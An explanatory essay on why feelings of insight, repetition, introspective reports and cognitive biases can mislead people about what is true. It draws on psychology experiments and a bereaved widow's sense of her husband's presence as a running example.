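*The dark side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 300 people. Warren (2019) describes the procedure in *Eureka moments have a "dark side"*. Participants read 26 statements that each contained a scrambled word, such as "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea". They had 20 seconds to unscramble the word before the answer appeared, and they rated how true the statement was. Half of the statements were false, including the one about the Cocos Islands, which belong to Australia.

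People solved about 60% of the anagrams, and they rated statements whose anagrams they had solved as truer than statements whose anagrams they had not, whether or not the statements were true. Ratings were higher still on the 39% of trials where people had an "Aha!". Laukkonen and colleagues report an effect size of d = 0.63 for these cases. The measure d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Unscrambling "Indonesia" gives a person no evidence about who governs the Cocos Islands, so the likelihood ratio of the insight is about 1, and it shouldn't have changed anyone's belief.

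Two years later, in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) used claims that are very hard to check, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion" and "It is useless to pursue justice". They recruited two samples of 1,500 people, the second to replicate the first. Some people had to unscramble the last word of each claim, while others just read it. In the first sample, the anagram group rated the claims' truth at 6.62 on average, on a scale from 1 to 12, and the other group rated it at 5.75 (d = 0.46). The gap was smaller in the second sample (d = 0.29). Within the anagram group, the average rating in the first sample was 7.21 when people had an "Aha!" moment and 6.35 when they didn't. This effect was small but almost the same in both samples (d = 0.23 and 0.25).

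In a further experiment with 1,564 people, the researchers had some solve the anagram as part of the statement and others solve it separately, then wait ten seconds before seeing the statement. The first group gave higher ratings (6.94 against 5.98, d = 0.50). An "Aha!" raised ratings by almost a whole point in the first group but made hardly any difference after the delay. The feeling apparently has to coincide with the statement to raise ratings, as if people took the feeling to be about whatever they were considering at the time.

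This finding calls for caution. The analysis included only 676 of the 1,564 people, partly because the researchers left out anyone who had an "Aha!" every time or never. Cause and effect could also run the other way. Someone who already thinks free will is an illusion may find "illusion" easier to unscramble at the end of that sentence, which would make an "Aha!" more likely. The delay would remove this effect too, because those people solved the anagram without seeing the sentence. Laukkonen and colleagues found that the most believable claims didn't produce more "Aha!" experiences than the least believable ones, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since people differ in what they believe. The comparison between the two groups avoids the problem because the researchers assigned people at random. However, it only measures the effect of solving an anagram inside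 a statement, and the "Aha!" may be only part of that effect.

People can also mistake an insight for a memory. In 2007, Sonya Dougal and Jonathan Schooler found that people were more likely to say they had seen a word earlier if they had just solved an anagram of it. *The role of revelation in the revelation effect in episodic recognition* suggests that this happens partly because people reverse an "if–then" statement. They may believe that they remember insights well, and then wrongly conclude that a word that comes with an "Aha!" must be one they remember.

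### Producing false insights

In the anagram experiments, people's insights were themselves mostly correct, since the scrambled word really was "Indonesia". In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) produced wrong insights using semantic priming, which means bringing an idea to mind by showing people related words. In their first experiment, 150 students studied lists of ten related words, including a gardening list with "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling". After each list, the students solved four anagrams, one of which was misleading. The misleading anagram after the gardening list looked like a scrambled "gardener" but was really "endanger", which shares all but one of its letters.

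Students had an "Aha!" about a wrong answer on 37% of the misleading anagrams, compared with 7% to 9% of the others, a very large effect (d between about 1.5 and 1.7). In one version of the test, they solved only 4% of the misleading anagrams and had false insights on 39%, so at least nine in ten of their insights about these anagrams were wrong. In Salvi's data, about nine in ten insights were right.

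A second experiment, with 150 people online, separated the two sources of error. People had false insights on 24% of the misleading anagrams when both the word list and the arrangement of the letters pointed to the wrong answer. The rate was 12% with only the list, 7% with only the letters and 9% with neither. Mourners may likewise hear a dead person's footsteps only when they have that person in mind and also hear a real sound, such as a creak on the stairs.

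False insights felt slightly weaker than correct ones, at 5.81 against 6.12 on a ten-point scale in the first experiment and 5.43 against 6.06 in the second. In Danek and Wiley's *What about False Insights?* (2017), people who tried to work out how magic tricks were done also felt more certain and more pleased when they were right. But the averages in Grimmer's experiments are too close for anyone to reliably use the difference to pick out their own false insights. Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023), in *The illusion of insight*, found that detailed warnings made false insights less common but didn't prevent them.

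### Ideas that nobody can look up

Outside the laboratory, many ideas don't have a known right answer. McGuinness and colleagues reanalysed diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks. They noted whether it came with an "Aha!" and rated how creative it was, then rated the same ideas again six months later. The average ratings were:

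| Ideas | At the time | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, with "Aha!" | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, without "Aha!" | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, with "Aha!" | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without "Aha!" | 3.16 | 3.80 |

Only the writers' "Aha!" ideas lost value. McGuinness and colleagues think the feeling made these ideas seem better than they were, an effect they call the "Aha! glow". Physicists usually work on problems with one correct solution, so they can compare a new idea with what they already know. Writers can't do this, because a story can succeed in many ways.

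The diaries only weakly support this explanation. People rated the creativity of their own ideas, and no outside expert judged whether any were good or true, so a physicist could have come to rate a mistaken idea more highly. The writers were also about fifteen years older on average than the physicists, and the two groups surely differed in other ways. The pattern might also be partly statistical, because unusually high ratings tend to fall when people rate something again, and low ones tend to rise. The writers' "Aha!" ideas started highest and fell, while all the others started lower and rose.

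The researchers' second study avoids some of these problems by giving the same 100 people both kinds of task. Besides solving word puzzles, they thought of unusual uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box, and two judges rated the ideas. The average within-person correlation between the strength of an insight and the quality of the answer was 0.59 for the puzzles but only 0.16 for the unusual uses. Creativity is harder to score than a right answer, which probably explains part of this difference. Still, each extra point of insight raised people's ratings of their own ideas by 0.27 points and the judges' ratings by only 0.08.

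### Repetition

Familiarity alone can also make an idea seem true, without any flash of insight. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes the original experiment, in which Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", then repeated some of them among new ones two and four weeks later. People judged the repeated statements more valid than the new ones, whether or not they were true.

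*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies, with 31,184 participants, of whether repeating a statement makes it seem truer. The estimated effect was 0.37, on a scale very similar to d, after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. It didn't differ reliably between true, false and unverifiable statements. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), people saw some statements up to 27 times, and the more often a statement was repeated, the truer it seemed to them.

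The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to take in, and people treat this ease as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber point out that ease and truth often do go together in daily life, which is how people learn the habit. But *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* indicates that repetition can make a claim more believable even to people who accept the science against it. Someone who has often heard that the dead stay near might similarly find the thought easy to accept and take that as a reason to believe it.

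Ye and colleagues found that general warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference to the effect of repetition on how true statements seemed. That effect was much smaller, at 0.10, in studies that asked people to judge each statement's truth when they first saw it. When researchers told people that particular statements were false, repetition made those statements seem less true than new ones, though only a few studies have tested this.

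### Learning what a feeling is worth

These findings suggest that a feeling of certainty is informative where people have trained it by repeatedly finding out whether they were right. People who solve the "cheese" puzzle have read and heard the phrase "cottage cheese" many times, and others would have corrected them if they had used the wrong word. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned to associate ease with falsehood, and repetition then made statements seem less true to them. So people can at least relearn what a feeling of ease means.

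In *How and When?*, participants looked for hidden objects in pictures and had a stronger "Aha!" when they were right, although nobody told them whether they were. Feedback on the task itself is evidently unnecessary. But these people had been recognising objects all their lives and had often discovered their mistakes by looking again or reaching out. Word puzzles also allow a quick private check, since anyone who thinks of "cheese" can try it with all three clue words. The insight experiments didn't compare people who had received years of feedback with people who hadn't, so they don't directly test whether training matters, though it is reasonable to infer that it does.

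A person may have good reason to trust a feeling of certainty in one area and much less reason to trust the same feeling in another. The mathematician John Nash once believed that aliens were recruiting him to save the world. Laukkonen and colleagues recount his explanation that his ideas about supernatural beings "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did". He could write out a mathematical proof for colleagues to check for errors, but he had no comparable way to test his beliefs about aliens.

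While the widow's husband was alive, she could check her sense that he was in the room by looking up, and he was usually there. She may have learned to trust the feeling for good reason. Now she doesn't expect to see him, so seeing an empty chair no longer shows her that the feeling is wrong. She might still feel certain more often when he is there than when he isn't, but she can't establish that from her experience while he was alive. And since repeating a sentence or solving an anagram can make a claim feel truer without making it more likely, she has little reason to assume that her certainty adds much to the evidence.

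## How accurately people report their own minds

The widow's daughter has only her mother's report to go on, so she asks what the experience felt like, what might have brought it on, and what made her mother think it was Dad. Her mother can answer all three questions readily, but her answers aren't equally likely to be right. Psychologists have repeatedly found people giving false answers about the causes of their judgments and the reasons for their choices. It is harder to show that people are wrong about what an experience is like, because nobody else can observe it, and philosophers still disagree about how often this happens.

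### What people say about causes

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave the position of the stockings as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

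In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight tests of this kind, the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said "Tide", students almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said that it was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Some of these explanations may have been true, since about half of the students who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway. But the other students left out the word pairs, which had influenced their answer.

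People also credit causes that had no effect. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging as if by accident, and most solved the problem within 45 seconds. One said, "It just dawned on me." Even after persistent questioning, slightly fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Maier had first given some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the swinging cord hadn't.

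Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the causes of their judgments. They work out which cause would be plausible, often using ideas they share with everyone around them, and this feels like looking inward. If so, outsiders should be able to guess what people will say. Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows by giving women a job applicant's file and varying five facts about her, including whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant and then reported how each fact had affected their judgments. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect them. The correlations were:

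| Judgment | Reports and actual effects | Reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The women were right about why they had judged the applicant intelligent, probably because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence. But the outsiders were just as accurate, so the women's reports don't show that they had special access to their own thinking. Each correlation covers only five facts, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, for liking, sympathy and flexibility, the women's reports were clearly much closer to the outsiders' guesses than to the actual effects.

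Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether people know what caused their decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. The objection seems right, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know where an experience came from.

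The strongest recent evidence in favour of introspection concerns deliberate choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. People then reported how much weight they gave each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with weights they had estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. In a third study, about films, it was 0.57. Experts on decision-making had predicted only 0.44 for the homes.

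Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an outsider and paid the outsiders for accuracy. The outsiders still estimated the weights less accurately than the choosers did, which suggests that the choosers weren't relying only on common knowledge or on watching their own choices. But the choosers' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and those who considered themselves more insightful weren't reliably more accurate.

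These findings can be reconciled. All nine features were in plain view and were sensible reasons for preferring a home, and the researchers had told people to pay attention to how they chose, whereas the shoppers had no reason to think that position mattered. The widow can probably report accurately that she had been thinking about her husband that evening. She is less likely to know whether drowsiness or a creak contributed to her feeling that someone was there, because neither seems an obvious cause. If people around her explain such feelings as visits from the dead, a visit may seem so plausible that she believes she observed the cause when she inferred it.

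### Reasons for choices that people didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested the reasons people give for their choices more directly in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the person's reasons. Three times with each person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

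People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting those who later said they had suspected something. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a woman they had just turned down. One mentioned liking earrings, which only the rejected woman wore. On the whole, these explanations were as detailed and confident as explanations of real choices. When the researchers later described such a trick to people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed it. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

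Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), reports an experiment in which supermarket shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then sampled it again while explaining their choice. The researchers had secretly switched the contents of the containers, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) says that other researchers have replicated the effect in various areas, and that people sometimes come to like the rejected option more after the swap.

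Detection rates depend on the materials and on how researchers ask. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (2018), 60 people noticed 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% of swaps between sad ones. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014), only about 10% of adolescents objected at the time, but 55% to 58% counted as having noticed when researchers questioned them afterwards. Some may have noticed but been too polite to object, while others may have said they noticed only because the question suggested it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) supports the first possibility. It uses pupil measurements and behaviour to argue that many participants detect the swap without reporting it.

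Choice blindness experiments show that people sometimes make up a reason on the spot without realising it, but they don't measure how often this happens. Someone who misses a swap may just have a poor memory of a face they saw for a few seconds. If both women were smiling, a person who praises the wrong woman's smile could be giving the true reason for the original choice. Praise for earrings that the chosen woman wasn't wearing is better evidence of a made-up reason, because those earrings can't be why someone chose her.

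Skilled questioning seems to help. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an interviewer helped people describe how they had chosen, encouraging them to relive the moment in detail and not to justify their decision. With this help, people detected 80% of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with the right kind of attention. Alternatively, people may have remembered the faces better because they spent longer thinking about them. The interview would then have improved their memory of what they chose rather than their knowledge of why they chose it.

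The daughter may face a similar problem when she asks why the presence seemed to be her father. Her mother might say that it felt calm and patient, as he was. The mother may have recognised him by those qualities, or they may have come to mind only after she had decided who it was.

### What the experience was like

The errors described so far are about the causes of a judgment or choice. The widow could accept that people make these errors and still insist that she knows what she felt. Nisbett and Wilson would largely agree, since they grant that people know their current sensations and what they are paying attention to.

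In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that people make large mistakes about their experiences even while having them, and even when they are calm and take their time. Most people have felt joy many times, but they can't say whether it always feels the same, or whether it is located in the body, as easily as they can say how many wheels a car has. Schwitzgebel also describes his wife remarking that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He examines himself sincerely and finds no anger, but he thinks she is usually right, because she reads his face better than he reads his own mind. One could reply that he was angry without feeling angry, so his report about the feeling was correct. Schwitzgebel doubts that this reply can cover every such case.

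His example from vision is stronger. The eye picks up fine detail only in a central area one or two degrees wide, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Yet most people say they see a much wider area clearly at any moment, perhaps a square foot of the desk in front of them. Anyone can test this by staring straight ahead and slowly moving a playing card in from the side. The card has to come surprisingly close to the centre before a person can tell a jack from a queen.

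The card test measures what people can identify, which may differ from what they experience, because the brain might fill in detail that the eyes don't supply. Schwitzgebel therefore also asks people to pay attention to the outer parts of their visual field while their eyes move around. Most of those he has talked to conclude that only a small, quickly shifting area is clear, and that their first answer was wrong. He suspects they made the mistake because they looked straight at anything they were checking for clarity.

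These were informal conversations, and Schwitzgebel may have steered people towards his own view. But his argument doesn't depend on which answer is right. If the second answer is wrong, people made a large mistake about their visual experience after careful reflection. The main objection is that their experience changed when they began to examine it, which would make both answers true. But then people would be wrong to think they had corrected a mistake, and nobody could learn much about ordinary experience by examining it.

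The last example is conscious thought. When someone thinks of a prince, they may picture a face or hear a name in their head. Philosophers disagree about whether there is also an experience of thinking, besides such images and feelings. A group of them spent a week on this and related questions at a seminar in 2002, and at the end 17 said that there was such an experience and 8 said that there wasn't. Schwitzgebel finds it hard to believe that some people have this experience and others don't, when their bodies and behaviour are so similar.

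Schwitzgebel concedes that it is hard to be badly wrong about a severe pain or the look of a bright red object straight ahead. The widow's sense of presence, which had no colour, sound or touch, is closer to his example of thought. She is very likely right that something unusual happened to her, but she could more easily be wrong about whether the presence had a definite place in the room or how it differed from an especially strong thought of her husband.

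### Two defences of introspection

Peels (2016), in *The empirical case against introspection*, examines five experiment-based arguments against introspection and concludes that none shows it to be unreliable. His main objection is that many of the experiments don't test beliefs formed by introspection. He doesn't try to prove that introspection is reliable.

Dreams are a good example. In questionnaires from the 1930s to the 1950s, when most films were in black and white, between 17% and 29% of people said that they dreamed in colour. In studies since the 1960s, between 74% and 100% have said so. Schwitzgebel thinks it unlikely that dreams themselves changed so much, and concludes that many people described theirs wrongly. Peels replies that people answering a questionnaire about dreams rely on memory, whereas introspection concerns only what is happening now or has only just happened. This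 is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help the daughter much, because her mother spoke the next morning and so, by this standard, was remembering, as people almost always are when they report a vision.

Peels also answers the argument about vision. He says that people do have all the clear experiences they report, and are mistaken only in thinking they have them all at once. Even then, he says, they are right about how things seem, because it does seem to them that they see everything clearly at once. Schwitzgebel had already objected to this kind of reply by distinguishing two meanings of "seems". A person who says "it seems to me that the Democrats will lose" is giving an opinion, while a person who says that one line in an optical illusion seems longer is describing how it looks. It is hard to be wrong about what one's opinion is, but the opinion may still misdescribe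 the experience. Since most people in Schwitzgebel's conversations withdrew their first description after a closer look, I-beliefs of this kind look less secure than Peels suggests.

 (An I-belief is a belief about one's own experience.)

Peels is more persuasive about vividness. People who say they have vivid mental images don't reliably do better at tasks such as rotating a shape in the mind. Schwitzgebel lists 21 studies that found no link between reported vividness and performance, 10 that found one and 13 with mixed results, and he suspects that many people misjudge their own imagery. Peels points out that people can compare their own images with one another but not with anyone else's. Two people could therefore have similar images and call them "vivid" and "dim" without either being wrong. If so, a listener learns little from hearing that a vision was vivid, even when the speaker is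 honest and accurate.

In *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, Smithies (2013) grants for the sake of argument that introspection is unreliable, but denies that this puts it on a par with the senses. He distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In a "brute error", a person responds properly to misleading evidence, as when someone believes a perfect hallucination. In a "basing error", the person has good evidence but fails to respond to it properly. His example of a basing error is an initiation rite in which someone threatens you with a red-hot poker and then touches your neck with an ice cube. You think you feel burning heat, but you actually feel cold.

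Smithies holds that all mistakes in introspection are basing errors, or failures to base a belief properly on one's evidence, because the experience itself is the evidence for beliefs about it. A feeling of cold can't be misleading evidence that one feels heat. He accepts that people often can't use this evidence, so an ideal reasoner would correctly answer many questions that real people get wrong. His view may rescue the old idea that the mind has a special kind of access to itself. But the daughter needs to know how often reports like her mother's are wrong, and that rate is the same whichever kind of error causes the mistakes.

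### Looking inward for bias

If the widow wonders whether longing has affected her judgment, she will probably examine her own thoughts to find out. The psychologist Emily Pronin has found that people who do this see no sign of bias and conclude that there was none. She calls this misplaced trust the introspection illusion, and she thinks it helps explain the bias blind spot, people's tendency to see more bias in others than in themselves.

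In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross asked Stanford students to compare themselves with other students on several good and bad qualities. The students then read that 70% to 80% of people rate themselves as better than average on such qualities, and were asked how accurate their own ratings had been. Of those who had rated themselves as better than average, 63% said their ratings were accurate, 13% said they had been too modest, and only 24% said they had been too generous.

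Any one of these students could have been right, since some people really are better than average, but they can't all have been. If 75 people in a group of 100 put themselves in the top half, at least 25 of them are mistaken. Reading about the bias persuaded few of the students that they might have overrated themselves.

In *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior* (2007), Pronin and Matthew Kugler examined why people think they are less biased than others. They found that people rely more on thoughts than on behaviour when judging their own bias, but not when judging other people's. Lack of access to other people's thoughts doesn't fully explain the difference, because observers still saw more bias in another person when the researchers told them what that person had been thinking. People stopped claiming to be less biased than others only after learning how much of judgment happens outside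 awareness.

Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people mistakenly assume they can see how they reached a judgment because they know much about their own minds that others don't, such as what they are attending to and what they plan to do. People also rarely find out that they were wrong.

The widow might look inward and find plenty of longing but no moment at which it produced her sense of a presence. This is very weak evidence that longing played no part, because she probably wouldn't have noticed its influence. She would find no such moment in either case, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. The same goes for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. None of this shows that she is biased, but she can't rule out bias by searching her thoughts.

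### "I saw an angel"

Someone who says "I saw an angel" is describing an experience and also drawing a conclusion about what was there. "I saw a shining figure with wings" is more cautious, and "I saw a patch of light about as tall as a person" is more cautious still. A coat, a lamp or a dream could explain the patch of light much more easily than the winged figure, so it matters which description fits the experience.

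People's beliefs about the world can affect how they describe their experiences. Schwitzgebel says he knows there is cheese in his burrito better than he knows what the burrito tastes like, and that he may call the taste "cheesy" partly because he knows about the cheese. This does no harm, since he can open the burrito and look. But someone who already believes an angel came may describe a patch of light as having wings, and then cite the wings as evidence of an angel.

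An example with invented numbers shows how much errors in reporting could matter. Suppose that a person visited by an angel has a 0.9 probability of experiencing a winged figure. On a night without an angel, the person has a 1 in 10,000 probability of that experience and a 1 in 100 probability of seeing a vague patch of light. If people always described their experiences correctly, a report of a winged figure would have a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,000. Now suppose that one in ten people who see a vague light report a winged figure. The probability of such a report without an angel rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011, and the ratio falls to about 800.

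Once the person who saw the light accepts her own description of it, she is in much the same position as the listener, because she is reasoning from wings she never saw. Before anyone suggests what the light might have been, a careful questioner can limit this error by asking how tall it was, whether it had edges and whether it moved.

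## Biases in interpreting an unusual experience

Suppose the widow accurately reports that one evening she felt that someone was in the room. She still has to decide what caused the feeling, and over the next few weeks she notices what seem to be clues. The lamp by her husband's chair flickers on their anniversary, a medium gives her a message that fits him well, and her brother dreams of a death the night before he hears of it. Several biases can affect how she interprets these clues. A bias makes a conclusion easier to reach than the evidence warrants, but the conclusion may still be true.

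### Seeing patterns and agents in noise

People readily find shapes and connections in random material. In *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, Whitson and Galinsky (2008) argued that people do this more when they feel they have no control, because a pattern makes the world seem predictable again. If so, a recently bereaved person should be especially likely to connect a flickering lamp with an anniversary.

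In one of six experiments on the effects of lacking control, 36 people did a puzzle task. Some got random feedback that their answers couldn't affect, while the others got no feedback. Everyone then looked at grainy pictures, including 12 from which the researchers had removed the hidden object. The random-feedback group saw something in an average of 5.16 of the 12, and the others in 3.47. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time, so the result didn't meet the usual 5% standard. In another experiment, 25 people recalled a threatening situation that they either could or couldn't control, then looked at ten pictures of random dots. Those who recalled lacking control saw images in an average of 2.92 pictures, and the others in 0.92. In other experiments, people who recalled lacking control were also more inclined to believe in superstitions and conspiracies.

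Whitson and Galinsky admitted that their samples were small but thought the effects must be real, since only large effects reach significance in small samples. This is a reason for caution, because if only significant results get published, the published effects will look larger than they are. Later studies had mixed results. In *Lacking Control: Situation Valence, Effects of Perceived Control, and Illusory Pattern Perception*, people without control saw more patterns in negative situations but fewer in positive ones. In *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, van Elk and Lodder (2018) ran seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the detection of agents, and found no effect on any of them. They also reanalysed the earlier studies and found strong signs of publication bias.

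People certainly see patterns in noise, but there is only poor evidence that losing control makes them do it more. The people in these experiments also spent just a few minutes recalling a bad experience, which is very different from losing a husband, so the results can't show what bereavement does.

The psychologist Justin Barrett proposed that people evolved a "hyperactive agency detection device", which makes them quick to attribute an unexplained noise to an agent, meaning a being that acts on purpose. This bias fits Nesse's smoke detector principle, since it is safer to mistake a breaking branch for a prowler than the reverse. Barrett thought the resulting false alarms encourage belief in spirits and gods.

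If people have a hypersensitive agency detection device, they should sense agents that aren't there more often when they are frightened. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, tested this in six experiments with 233 people, using threatening pictures, horror music and a dark basement in virtual reality. None of these increased false detections, and in the tasks that asked people to spot a human, they generally leaned towards saying that nobody was there. But the threats had little to do with the agents people were looking for. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, therefore sent 199 people into a foggy virtual forest that contained no beings, and told some of them that hostile beings lived there. These people didn't report significantly more beings than the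 people who expected neutral ones. A few other studies have found that threat does increase false detections, and researchers can't ethically make people fear for their lives, so the question isn't completely settled.

Expecting an agent seems to matter more than fearing one. In *Agency detection in predictive minds*, Andersen, Pfeiffer and colleagues found that people made many more false detections in a virtual forest when they thought they were likely to meet someone. In *I see moving people* (Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol, 2026), 74 people watched moving dots that formed a walking figure half the time. The researchers told some of them that 75% of the displays contained a walker and others that 25% did. Those who expected more walkers said "yes" more often, especially when many extra dots obscured the display. But as the displays became noisier, both groups became more inclined to say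 that nobody was there, which is the opposite of what an oversensitive detector would do.

Evidence on whether believers make more false detections is mixed too. *Paranormal believers are more prone to illusory agency detection than skeptics* reports that believers in the paranormal more often saw a walker that wasn't there, although traditional religious belief made no difference. The 2019 and 2026 experiments with walkers found no direct link with supernatural belief. Van Leeuwen and van Elk, in *Seeking the Supernatural*, suggest that people mostly learn general beliefs, such as "God exists", from those around them. They distinguish these from personal beliefs, such as "God appeared to me last night". On this view, the widow already had the idea that the dead stay near, and she used it to explain her feeling.

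### Messages that could fit anyone

A few weeks later, a medium tells the widow that her husband knows she has been hard on herself. She is amazed because this is true. Psychologists call this subjective validation, in which a person judges a statement accurate and its source reliable because the statement fits their own life.

The classic demonstration is Forer (1949), *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*. Forer gave his 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their hobbies, ambitions and personal characteristics, and a week later handed each of them a personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, mostly from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." The students rated how well the sketch revealed their personality, from 0 to 5, and the average was about 4.3. They gave the questionnaire the same average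 rating. When Forer read out the first statement and asked who had something similar, every hand went up.

Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, a review of the many studies that repeated Forer's demonstration, point out that people accept statements like Forer's because they are true. Of Forer's 39 students, 38 said they tended to be critical of themselves, and they were probably right. Their mistake was to credit the questionnaire. Forer found no significant relationship between how many statements a student accepted and how highly the student rated the questionnaire. One student accepted only 5 of the 13 statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4.

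The likelihood ratio shows the mistake. Suppose a medium who really hears from the dead would always be right in calling a client self-critical. A medium who hears nothing would be right about 38 times in 39. The ratio is 1 ÷ (38/39), or about 1.03, so the widow has learned almost nothing about the medium. Even ten correct, independent statements of this kind would multiply the odds by only 1.3.

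The Barnum effect is among the best supported in this field. According to Dickson and Kelly, most studies found that people rate a personality sketch as more accurate when they think it was written for them, and nearly all found that people prefer flattering sketches. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 2,269 psychology students took a fake test online. Of these, 85% rated it as effective, and 77% said they would be willing to use it in their future work as psychologists.

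People's answers depend on how researchers ask, though. Dickson and Kelly describe work by Roger Greene in which people rated a general sketch as accurate but, when he asked directly, denied that it described them as unique individuals. They could evidently tell that the sketch would suit their classmates too, but most people don't think to ask themselves whether a description also fits others.

People can mistake a general message for a personal one even without a medium. If a widow senses her late husband telling her not to worry and to stop blaming herself, the words will seem very like him, but they would suit most husbands and most widows. A message about where he hid the shed key would be much stronger evidence if it came from a medium, since few strangers could guess the answer. If it came from her own inner voice, she would have to consider whether she had once known where the key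 was and forgotten.

### Base rates and coincidences

A man dreams that an old friend has died, and the next morning he learns by phone that it is true. To judge how strong the dream is as evidence, he needs to know how often dreams match events by chance. People tend to give too little weight to this kind of general frequency, called a base rate, when they have a vivid case in front of them.

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One described Jack, who took no interest in politics and enjoyed carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

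A description has the same likelihood ratio for both groups, so by Bayes' rule the two groups' answers should differ only because their prior odds do. The prior odds were 30 to 70 in one group and 70 to 30 in the other, so the odds implied by their answers should differ by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4. If people in the first group say there is a 50% chance that a man is an engineer, people in the second should say about 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%.

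People did understand the numbers. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man picked at random and gave no description, typical answers were 30% in one group and 70% in the other. But when they described a man as able, motivated and popular with his colleagues, which reveals nothing about his job, people disregarded the numbers, and the typical answer in both groups was 50%.

Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, repeated the experiment and found that people used the base rates much more when they drew the descriptions at random themselves. People evidently do better when they can see that chance is involved. The brother can't see this, because he knows of only one dream and one phone call, and none of the other nights or other dreamers.

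Suppose that on any night a person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dream that matches a later event by pure coincidence. The rate is invented, but it allows a calculation. The chance of at least one matching dream in a year is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^365 ≈ 0.036

About 3.6% of people will have such a dream each year, or about 36,000 people in a city of a million. Over 50 years, one person's chance of having one is about 84%.

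Almost any outrageous thing is likely to happen in a large enough sample, a principle the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller called the law of truly large numbers (quoted in CHANCE, a course on statistics in the news). In *Miracle on Probability Street* (2004), the writer Michael Shermer calculated that one-in-a-million events happen 295 times a day in America.

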